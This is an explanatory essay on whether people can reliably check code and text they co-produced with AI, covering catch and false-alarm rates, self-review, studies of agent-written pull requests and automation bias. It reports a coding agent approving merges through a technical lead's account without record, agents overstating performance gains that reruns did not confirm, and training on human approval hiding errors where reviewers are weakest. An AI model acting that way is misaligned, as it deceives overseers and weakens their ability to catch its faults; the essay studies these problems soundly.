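# Can humans reliably oversee work they co-produced with an AI?

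## Oversight, co-production and how reliability is measured

People now write much of their code, text and analysis with AI models, and the person who worked with the model often decides whether the result is good enough to use. For example, a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent (an AI system that can edit files and run commands by itself) for a function that calculates refunds. The first version ignores discount codes, so she asks the agent to include them. The second version rounds each item separately, so she tells the agent to round the total instead. She renames two variables, runs the tests, sees them pass, reads the changed lines and approves the function.

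Suppose the function still refunds the postage twice whenever a customer returns an order in two parcels, and no test covers that case. This is a silent defect, an error that gives no outward sign. The programmer has some advantages in finding it because she knows what she asked for and which versions failed. But she has also spent forty minutes steering the agent towards this version and wants to finish.

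Her way of checking is common. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. To review the agents' code, 56% said they inspect the changed lines, 38% rely on automated tests and 21% on another developer. About half (51%) find it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents produce. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so they may check less thoroughly than they report.

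GitHub, a platform where developers store and review code, has a rule for a case much like hers. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when Copilot, its coding agent, finishes a task and requests a person's review, that person's approval does not count towards the approvals a repository requires, so somebody else has to approve as well. Whether the rule is worth the second reviewer's time depends on how much the first reviewer misses.

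### What oversight requires

Oversight means judging an AI's output or actions with the power to correct or reject them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines it as monitoring and intervening, but adds that an organisation has to assign the job deliberately. Oversight should cover actions as well as output because an agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving a trace in the code it hands over. Of the developers who told Wu and colleagues that they read at least most of an agent's code carefully, 61% also said they often let some type of action through without a close look.

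Approval alone does not amount to oversight. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) consider a person who must click "approve" before every decision takes effect but does so without real judgement. That person is a working part of the process but does not oversee it. A record of approval is even weaker evidence of oversight. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) found that platform records at a small financial software company could not show whether a person had decided to approve a change or an agent had done so through that person's account.

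*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for an overseer from earlier work: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, command of one's own faculties (which an exhausted overseer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. The programmer has the means to intervene. Working with the agent probably gave her more knowledge than a stranger would have, but it may have reduced her command of her faculties and her motivation. It may also have encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Whether she should check the function depends on whether her added knowledge outweighs these possible drawbacks.

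### The range of co-production

Co-production is making an output with an AI by prompting, choosing, editing, writing jointly or directing agents. The co-producer is the person who took part and may later have to check the result. An outside reviewer checks the result without having helped make it.

In the lightest form of co-production, a person asks a model for five headlines and picks one, deciding the output without writing any of it. An editor does more, cutting and rewriting a model's draft. In joint writing, the person and the model alternate so closely that both can contribute to a single sentence. A person who directs agents may set a goal, leave them to work alone for hours, and then read the results.

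*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts the directing end of this range by the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares both planning and execution with the agent, and can take over its part at any time. A consultant supplies preferences and direction while the agent leads. An approver is less involved in the work, and an observer less still. The paper treats the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step. An organisation can therefore partly choose how much a person co-produces.

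People also move within this range. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) describes how designers can watch an agent, edit part of its work, then demonstrate a direction and delegate the rest. The programmer with the refund function directed, edited and approved within one sitting. So "co-producer" covers people with very unequal knowledge of the output, from someone who considered every line to someone who typed one sentence and left until the work was done. Applying a finding about the first to the second requires further argument.

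People can also let an AI start and do most of the work while keeping the final decision. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests (proposed code changes that others can inspect before they are merged into the codebase), nearly all from mid-2025. With three of the five tools they studied, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests but authorised fewer than 0.1% of the merges.

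Reviewing and co-producing overlap more than these categories suggest. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared human review comments on AI-generated and human-written pull requests in the same repositories. Instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failure, made up 26% of the comments on AI-generated pull requests and under 2% of those on human-written ones. A reviewer who gives such instructions has started to co-produce the code, and may well approve the next version as though they had no part in it.

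### Scalable oversight

A competent person can check a refund function, but an AI model can also produce more code in a day than anyone can read, or a research argument in a field where the model is stronger than the reader. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided, usually by giving the human judge AI help. The best-known methods are debate, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and process supervision. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes scalable oversight as one of two leading candidates for training AI on tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement errs systematically, so that a person's approval is poor evidence that the work is right. The methods still depend on people. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes even recursive reward modelling,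 which delegates much of the evaluation to other models, as "ultimately grounded in human judgement". This dependence is fairly general, because people need oversight only where they cannot yet trust the AI's verdict, and there the verdict has to rest on something outside the AI. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) accordingly counts limited attention and expertise among the bottlenecks of the whole effort. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

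### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a person checks. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker identifies as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects or wrongly changes. Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that the checker judges correctly, combines the two, so it can be high even when the checker catches no errors, if few outputs are wrong.

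Accuracy can rank a checker who catches no errors above one who catches most of them. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A checker who approves everything is right about the 900 correct outputs, and so is 90% accurate. A careful checker who catches 80 of the wrong outputs but also rejects 90 of the correct ones is right about 890, and so is 89% accurate.

| Checker | Wrong outputs caught (of 100) | Correct outputs rejected (of 900) | Accuracy | Wrong outputs approved |
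|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 100 |
| Careful | 80 | 90 | 89% | 20 |
| Rejects 170 at random (on average) | 17 | 153 | 76.4% | 83 |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0 |

Accuracy becomes a more misleading measure of oversight as AI improves, because approving everything scores higher. If the AI has an error rate *e* and the checker has a catch rate *c* and a false alarm rate *f*, the checker's accuracy is *ec* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). This exceeds the accuracy of approving everything only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. When one output in ten is wrong, the catch rate must be more than nine times the false alarm rate. When one in a hundred is wrong, it must be more than ninety-nine times as high, and hardly any human checker will manage that.

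The catch rate is not enough on its own either, as the bottom row of the table shows. Reading the two rates together also helps distinguish two ways that co-producing work might make someone worse at checking it. If a co-producer becomes more lenient, she rejects less of everything, and both rates fall. If she becomes less able to tell correct work from incorrect work, her catch rate falls while her false alarm rate stays the same or rises. A stricter standard would help with the first problem but do little for the second, which calls for better information or another reviewer.

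In ordinary work nobody knows how many outputs were wrong to begin with, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from the logs. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors or by using outputs whose faults they already know. An organisation can count how often its checkers reject or correct something, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends verifying those rates before believing any declaration that human oversight exists. It also warns that a high correction rate does not by itself mean good oversight. In the table, for example, the careful checker and the random one both reject 170 outputs, but the careful one catches almost five times as many errors.

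What the user of the outputs cares about is how many errors get through:

**errors left after checking = error rate × share of errors missed**

For the careful checker, the remaining error rate is 10% × 20% = 2%, or 20 wrong outputs in the original 1,000. The formula assumes that she fixes or discards every error she catches and introduces no new ones. If she responds to ten of her 90 false alarms by changing a correct function into a faulty one, 30 errors remain.

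An AI's error rate and the share of its errors that reviewers miss are not independent. Bowkis and colleagues argue, about AI-generated research, that training on human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose such training cuts the error rate from 10% to 4% but raises the share missed from 20% to 50%. After checking, 2% of the outputs are still wrong, the same as before the training.

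### How high is high enough

Whether a catch rate counts as reliable depends on the harm that missed faults could do. Twenty faulty functions in a thousand might mean some annoyed customers and extra work for the accounts department if the functions process refunds, but would be intolerable if they calculate drug doses. Severity also matters within a set of outputs, since a checker who catches 80 cosmetic faults and misses 20 security holes has the same catch rate as one who catches 80 security holes and misses 20 cosmetic faults. Baum and Laux point out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", so somebody has to set the threshold and defend it. False alarms matter too, because each one creates rework and tempts people to skip the next check.

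The threshold also depends on what other checks exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term defence-in-depth for several layers of independent safeguards, arranged so that if one fails the others still prevent harm. A second checker who catches 80% of errors would reduce the 20 that the careful checker misses to four, but only if they do as well on those errors as on others. If both checkers overlook the same things, as they might when neither considers that an order could be returned in two parcels, nearly all 20 errors will remain.

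A co-producer also can't assume that a second person will review the work. Of the 33,596 AI-generated pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined, 61% had no recorded review, though some people presumably read the changes without leaving a record. Among those with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed by AI alone and 10% by humans alone. Repository owners can now also let Copilot's own approval count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), though the setting is off by default. The less review there is after the co-producer's own, the larger the share of errors she has to catch herself.

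### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The phrase "human–AI collaboration" covers both whether people can judge work they made with an AI and whether they can judge well when an AI helps with the judging. Only the first question applies when the programmer reads through the refund function by herself. The second applies when a colleague who had no part in writing the function reviews it using a second model's list of suspected bugs. The colleague reaches an AI-assisted verdict, which is a human judgement formed with an AI's help. Both questions apply if the programmer asks the agent that wrote the function whether it is correct and approves it based on the reply.

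How AI help affects people's ability to catch errors and how co-producing the work affects it are separate questions. If a model's critique raised the share of errors that outside reviewers catch from 50% to 70%, co-producers might gain as much, or they might dismiss objections to choices they remember making. Even if co-producers miss more errors than outsiders when both check unaided, AI help might close the gap. Separating the two effects requires four groups, co-producers and outside reviewers each with and without AI help, to check the same outputs containing known errors.

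## Whether a co-producer counts as an independent reviewer

The programmer read the changed lines of the refund function before she approved it, so somebody did check the code. But she had also spent forty minutes getting it into that state, and there is a fairly simple argument that her check is worth less than a stranger's:

1. A check is worth something only if it catches errors that production let through.
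2. The co-producer has already let those errors through once.
3. What caused her to miss them is still at work when she checks.
4. Nothing she gains by taking part makes up for this.

Therefore her approval is a weaker safeguard than an outside reviewer's.

The conclusion compares the co-producer with an outside reviewer but doesn't establish how good either one is. She might catch many errors and still catch fewer than an outsider would. But an outsider who approves the work without reading it will do worse than she does.

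### Objections to the premises

A check has uses besides catching errors. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, point out that code review also spreads knowledge through a team, helps newcomers and supports governance. A check can also prevent errors, since a programmer who knows she will have to sign for the function may give the agent more careful instructions. These benefits matter when a team decides how to spend its reviewers' time, but they don't help anyone find a defect already in the function, such as the double postage refund. The premise therefore holds when the aim is to find errors in a finished output.

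By the time the work is finished, nearly every co-producer has already missed any errors in the request, but only one who followed the work closely has also missed the agent's errors. A person who asks for code in one sentence, leaves for an hour and then reads the result is seeing the agent's work for the first time, much as an outsider would. But she wrote the request, and if she forgot that customers can return an order in two parcels, she may well miss the omission again when she compares the code with what she asked for.

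Some causes of error are temporary. If the programmer missed a faulty condition because a colleague interrupted her, she has a decent chance of seeing it the next morning. But she will miss it again if the cause was her belief that the shop never splits a return, and so will anyone who learned the shop's rules from her. The argument holds only if most of the surviving errors come from lasting causes such as false beliefs, habits or a wish to be finished.

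The claim that nothing makes up for these handicaps is the easiest of the four to challenge. An outside reviewer has to work out from the code what the programmer already knows about how it was written. In the blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, practitioners often complain that when an agent wrote the code, there may be nobody to ask why it is the way it is. If the co-producer's knowledge is valuable enough, her check could be better than an outsider's even if the rest of the argument is correct.

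### A second pass by the same person

Someone who has missed an error once is likely to miss it again, because the errors that survive a person's first look are mostly the ones that person is bad at seeing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of work contains 100 errors. The co-producer catches 90% of the fifty that are easy for her and 10% of the fifty that are hard, so on average she catches half of all errors. She reads the work once while producing it, fixes what she finds, and later reads it again as its reviewer.

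| | Easy for her | Hard for her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors at the start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Caught on her first pass | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Left after her first pass | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Caught on her second pass | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Caught by an outside reviewer instead | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25 |

The co-producer's catch rate falls from 50% on her first pass to 18% on her second, although she is just as skilled and careful as before. An outside reviewer who also catches half of all errors, but whose blind spots are unrelated to hers, catches about half of what is left. Of the 50 errors left after her first pass, 41 remain if she does the second pass herself and 25 remain if the outsider does it.

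Her disadvantage comes entirely from being better at catching some kinds of error than others. If she had a 50% chance of catching each error, whatever its kind, her second pass would also catch 25.

The example assumes that the causes of her misses last, so her chances are the same on both passes. A break might improve them, but to match the outsider, she would have to catch about 46% of the hard errors on the second pass instead of 10%. The example also assumes that she really read everything the first time. If she didn't, her review is partly a first pass and will do better than 18%.

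Assuming unrelated blind spots favours the outsider, because two checkers may overlook the same things. If 80% of the errors that are hard for her are also hard for the outsider, and 80% of those that are easy for her are also easy for the outsider, the outsider catches about 15 of the remaining 50. If their blind spots are identical, the outsider catches nine, the same as she does. Training an AI on human approval may increase this overlap, if Bowkis and colleagues are right that such training concentrates the remaining mistakes where human reviewers are weakest.

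The example also assumes that the outsider is as skilled as she is, but its conclusion doesn't depend much on this. An outsider whose blind spots are unrelated to hers needs an average catch rate of only 18% to equal her second pass. Such an outsider could know much less about the refund function and still be the better second reader. However, the example leaves out false alarms, and a reviewer who doesn't know what the function is for would probably raise more of them.

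### Author or tool

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured how often the co-producer is the only person who checks the work. They sampled 3,000 public GitHub repositories that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, and retrieved 2,860 of them. Because agents wrote almost no pull requests before 2025, the comparison mostly covers May 2025 to February 2026. For each project, they identified who took part in discussing each merged pull request, then averaged the results across projects.

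| People who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the developer who invoked the agent or wrote the code | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agent-written and human-written code went unreviewed about equally often. But the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, whereas the author was the only person to examine 21.5% of the human-written ones. The gap also appears within individual projects, so it does not come from agents being popular in projects with lax review habits.

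Whether agent-written pull requests get less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether the agent counts as a tool or as the author. If it is a tool, the developer who invoked it is the author, and someone else reviewed 25.4% of the agent-written pull requests, compared with 48% of the human-written ones. If the agent is the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the share of agent-written pull requests with independent review rises to 65.5%. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible.

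The four-premise argument is a reason to ask about particular errors instead of settling who the author is. Suppose the agent rounds a figure wrongly in a file that the programmer has not opened. She neither made nor overlooked that error, so she is a fresh reader when she first reads the file. But she is not a fresh reader of the missing two-parcel case, because she left it out of her own instructions. After several rounds of steering, she has read most of the code at least once, so fewer of the remaining errors are new to her. The counts record who commented, not what each person had read beforehand, so we can't tell from them what share of the pull requests in the 40.1% the developer read with fresh eyes.

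The logs may also show a developer as the author with one tool and as a reviewer with another, even when the developer did identical work. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how some agents submit pull requests under the user's account and others under their own. This could explain part of a contrast in the data of Chung and Hassan, who identified the initiator by the account behind the first commit. By that measure, humans started at least 95.6% of the pull requests made with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, while agents started nearly all of those made with Cursor, Devin and Copilot.

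The human-written column also includes code that people wrote with an AI's suggestions and submitted as usual, because Agarwal and colleagues could recognise an agent only by traces such as account names and branch names.

### Who reviews agent-written code

Projects now merge a smaller share of agent-written changes without human review. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in the Carnegie Mellon sample had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to roughly 12%, close to the rate for human-written ones, which had stayed at about 14%. (These figures pool all pull requests, so busy projects weigh more than in the table above.) Projects that merge without review seem to do so selectively, skipping review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but 25% of their bug fixes. The share of reviews that involve a second person has grown much less. Most of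 the improvement comes from changes that nobody used to review and that somebody, often the co-producer, now reviews.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, and compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth of a person's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

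Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that a reviewer with good reasons for greater trust would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. That inference is shaky because the agents received updates during the study, and if their code improved, an equally attentive reviewer would find more to approve and less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality, so it is unknown whether the reviewers' catch rate fell. They also did not separate reviewers who had invoked the agent from those who had not.

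The two findings could both be true, although Agarwal and colleagues present them as contradictory. Their figure measures whether anyone looked at a change, while Yu and colleagues' figures describe what regular reviewers did when they looked. The periods also barely overlap, since the habituation data run from January to July 2025, about when the fall in unreviewed merges began. If the same number of people had to review more code, reviews would naturally become both more frequent and shallower.

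In other repository studies too, mostly one person reviews agent-written code. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), the same developer both reviewed and modified the agent's contribution in 78.9% of pull requests, and 88.7% involved only one human. Having one person involved was the most common pattern even in large projects. These counts don't show whether that person had also invoked the agent, but anyone who modifies the code while reviewing it becomes a co-producer of the next version. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 717 pull requests inspected by hand. In 15.4% of the merged ones, reviewers had explicitly taken part by telling the agent to do more work or by committing changes themselves.

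Comparisons with human-written code depend heavily on which repositories are included. Duma and colleagues found that 61% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review across all the repositories in their data. In the repositories that also had human-written pull requests, only 29% of the agent-written ones went unreviewed, against 35% of the human-written ones. AI did much of this reviewing. Humans reviewed about 30% of the agent-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. As in the Carnegie Mellon data, agent-written code gets about as much human review as other code, at least in projects that handle both.

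According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), developers merged 9.6% of agent-written pull requests within two minutes and without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human-written ones. Two minutes is too short to read much, though a developer who watched the agent work may have read the code before the pull request existed.

An approval from a second account may not come from a second person. At the company Manji studied, all 263 merges into the main branch over about two weeks, excluding those by automated dependency updaters, had an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 cases, a coding agent had submitted the only such approval through the technical lead's account. The lead had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agent, and kept no record of which were which. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026),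 GitHub's log of which account approved a change lasts only 180 days and does not distinguish an approval from a review that only left a comment.

A real second person may not test anything either. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. In one, Devin reported cutting a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter test, another approved the change, and it was merged after 1.1 hours without anyone reporting that they had rerun the measurement. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes from various projects. Eighteen achieved the stated improvement, three improved speed by less than the agent had stated, and nine had no significant benefit or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the software's behaviour on inputs that no test covered.

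The agent's record in the repository was the best predictor of whether maintainers accepted its fixes. They accepted about a third of the fixes when that record was weak or missing and 70% when it was good. The tests and measurements that came with a fix made no detectable difference. Reviewers who rely on reputation will share blind spots even if they had little to do with the code. The outsider in the worked example, who reads everything and overlooks different things, is therefore better than many of the outside reviewers that projects actually have.

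### The self-review threat in auditing

Auditors face the same problem, because accounting firms also sell services whose results end up in the accounts they audit. In its international ethics code, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) calls this the self-review threat, meaning the threat that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment made" or of earlier work when relying on those results. One of the code's examples is an accountant who sets up a company's financial systems and then issues a report on how well they work.

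The definition applies regardless of who the author was. It covers earlier judgements as well as earlier work, so someone who only approved a choice is in the same position as someone who carried it out. Applied to software, it would cover the programmer whether the agent is an author or a tool, because she decided that rounding the total was right and now relies on that decision. Under the accountants' code, a self-review threat can also arise when an accountant uses a tool developed with that accountant's own knowledge or judgement.

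The code also counts more people as insiders than software teams usually do. The earlier work may have been done by anyone in the reviewer's firm, so a colleague does not automatically count as an outsider. A close relationship between a prospective reviewer and the person who did the work poses a different threat, which the code calls familiarity.

How a firm must respond to a self-review threat depends on the client. For most clients, the firm has to judge whether the threat is acceptable and, if it is not, remove it, reduce it or turn down the work. One safeguard IESBA suggests is having a suitable person from outside the team review the work. For public interest entities, which include publicly traded companies, IESBA considers no safeguard sufficient. A firm must not provide such a client with any service that might create a self-review threat to the audit, except for certain advice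 that arises during the audit.

This rule is strong support for treating co-producers as less than independent, but the code contains no figures on how many errors self-reviewing accountants miss. IESBA says it treats public interest entities more strictly because people have heightened expectations of the auditor's independence, and it requires auditors to be independent in appearance as well as in mind. Those reasons could justify a ban even if self-reviewers caught just as many errors as outsiders. A software team that wants fewer faulty refunds, and has no investors to reassure, would need evidence on how many errors self-reviewers catch before it copied the rule.

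Protecting independence can also mean losing useful knowledge of the client. The code describes an understanding of the client as fundamental to the quality of an audit, but it limits how long a person may keep auditing the same one. The partner in charge of auditing a public interest entity must normally step down after seven years and stay away for five. A partner whose continuity is especially important to the audit may stay for one more year, but only in rare cases, such as when the intended successor falls seriously ill.

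## Automation bias while working with an AI

A reviewer repeats her own mistakes only if what caused them still affects her when she looks again. Trust in the agent could be one such cause. If the programmer let the double postage refund through because the agent reported that everything worked, she may well accept that report again when she reviews the function.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows wrong output or advice, as the programmer would if the agent wrongly told her that the shop refunds postage on every parcel and she believed it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when the programmer sees the tests pass and so never asks what happens when an order comes back in two parcels.

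The idea comes from aviation research. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, traced both kinds of error to people relying on a machine's signals as a shortcut instead of finding the information and thinking it through themselves. They had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios that allowed either error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related experiment with 80 students in a basic flight simulator, half of whom had an automated aid. The students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who relied on the flight instruments alone.

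### Complacency, anchoring and justified trust

Complacency is a drop in monitoring after a machine has worked well for a while. It can cause automation bias, but a person can also watch an agent closely and still accept its claims about something they cannot judge. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies, as we would expect if complacency contributes to these errors.

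Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured both anchoring and automation bias in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but they also abandoned their own correct estimates for wrong ones from the AI at a rate of about 7%, which Rosbach and colleagues count as automation bias.

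In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier one. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but weighting the two about equally is not necessarily a mistake, because they also cite a benchmark by which moving about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice is generally rational.

It is often sensible to follow a machine that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues therefore define over-reliance as relying on a machine more than its accuracy and the importance of the task warrant. If 99 of an agent's 100 functions are correct, a programmer who approves the faulty one has made an error but has not necessarily shown bias. To demonstrate bias, researchers must show that people missed an error they would have found unaided, or accepted from a machine what they would have rejected from a person.

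### Checking figures from an AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 crowdworkers a checking task with clear right answers. Each participant saw ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as a company's indirect emissions for 2020, and participants had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

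Half of the participants first saw three correct figures, and the other half first saw three wrong ones. Four of the remaining seven figures were wrong, and only these seven counted towards the results. Some participants could reject a figure with a click, while others also had to type in the correct value. Half of the participants could win a small bonus for being among the most accurate.

People who had to type in the correct value rejected fewer figures. They missed more of the wrong ones but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for attitudes, age and other characteristics.

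The effort of making a correction may matter more to a co-producer than to an outside reviewer. If the programmer notices the double refund, she has to explain it to the agent, wait, and read another version, whereas approving the function takes one click. An outside reviewer can write a comment and leave the repair to her. Typing a number from a table takes much less effort than another round with an agent, so the experiment gives little idea of how large this effect would be in software. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge an AI's output and another correct it.

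Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view missed more errors. The sceptics rejected more figures, including more correct ones, but were more accurate overall.

The sceptics' advantage over the enthusiasts may depend on how often the AI was wrong. Four in seven of its figures were wrong, so suspicion helped, but false alarms reduce accuracy more when errors are rare. The researchers also did not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have been better checkers for other reasons.

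Participants probably missed many errors because they didn't understand the task's definitions, rather than because they deferred to the AI. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke one of the definitions. Someone who doesn't understand a definition will overlook the error whether a person or an AI extracted the figure. In one table, the AI's figure was correct, but seeing why took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

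Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without the AI's figures, so they cannot say how many of the misses were due to automation bias. The first three figures made no meaningful difference to later performance. This is some evidence that people do not quickly become complacent, but ten tables may be too few for complacency to develop. The bonus made no meaningful difference either.

### Building code with an agent

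Unlike the crowdworkers, who had no part in producing the figures, the people studied in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had to produce the work with AI as well as check it. The study began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. One described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

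They then asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks each. In each task, participants told an agent to write a function. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before submitting the function, they had to run a set of automated checks and pass them. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

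The researchers controlled the agent's first versions so that, in each round of three tasks, one was correct, one had a defect that made the checks fail, and one had a silent defect. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They were usually confident when they failed, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 (79%) of the 43 unresolved tasks that had a rating. Their confidence was hardly higher when they succeeded (in the first round it averaged 4.3, against 4.1 when they failed), so confidence ratings would be of little use for deciding which functions need a second reviewer.

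Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough on the task where they resolved the defect.

Most participants did check. The table shows how many silent-defect tasks reached each stage.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
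|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved it (including one per round by another route) | 10 | 18 |

In one task, the function had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not reveal the error. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a total other than zero.

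In six of the 43 failures, participants relied on the required checks alone. In 23, they added only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example. In five, they tested for a plausible but unrelated problem. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but misread it. In the remaining four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Automation bias is a natural explanation for the 29 failures in the first two groups, because these participants looked no further once the visible signs were good. However, some of them may not have known how to construct a better test. Automation bias explains the other 14 failures less well, because a programmer who wrote the function without AI could also choose the wrong test or misread its result.

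More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed multi-step work to AI agents were not detectably better at finding the defects than people who rarely did.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they solved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. Closer checking probably explains part of the gap, but anyone who finds a defect also has to spend time repairing it, so we cannot conclude that participants would have solved the other tasks with five more minutes.

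The improvement in the second round is also hard to interpret. Participants ran additional checks about as often as before, but they recognised the defect more often. They had practised and had learned from their results that a solution could pass the checks and still be wrong. One participant said the first results made them suspect a trap in the questions. In ordinary work, silent defects are rarer and people don't receive a score after three tasks.

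A visible failure may have made participants more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure renews scrutiny and that one success is enough to weaken it again. However, participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the effect merely wore off, the rate should have returned to roughly 39%, not fallen to 9%. The 11 tasks came from only six people, so chance could account for much of the drop.

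The results also depended heavily on which defects the researchers had planted, since participants resolved 75% of them in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The overall rates are rough because there were only 36 participants, with two silent defects each. More importantly, every participant had directed the agent, so the experiment doesn't compare them with outside reviewers.

### Understanding the tool

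An explanation of how the tool works might help people find errors, even if experience with agents doesn't. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job, with an assistant that offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

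Before writing letters with the AI assistant, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use it. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant generated and filtered its suggestions. Rismani and colleagues expected the second group to accept fewer flawed suggestions and write better letters. That group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but it tended to accept a larger share of flawed suggestions, and its letters contained more grammatical errors.

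Rismani and colleagues suspect that people who felt they understood the assistant trusted it too much. These people may also have been worse at spotting mistakes in English, since only 42% of the group with the fuller explanation were native speakers, against 67% of the other group. The researchers say they considered this imbalance in their analysis, but it is a serious problem when the errors are grammatical. Their pilot study of eight people also found the opposite pattern, with flawed suggestions making up 11% of those accepted by people with the fuller explanation and 22% of those accepted by the others.

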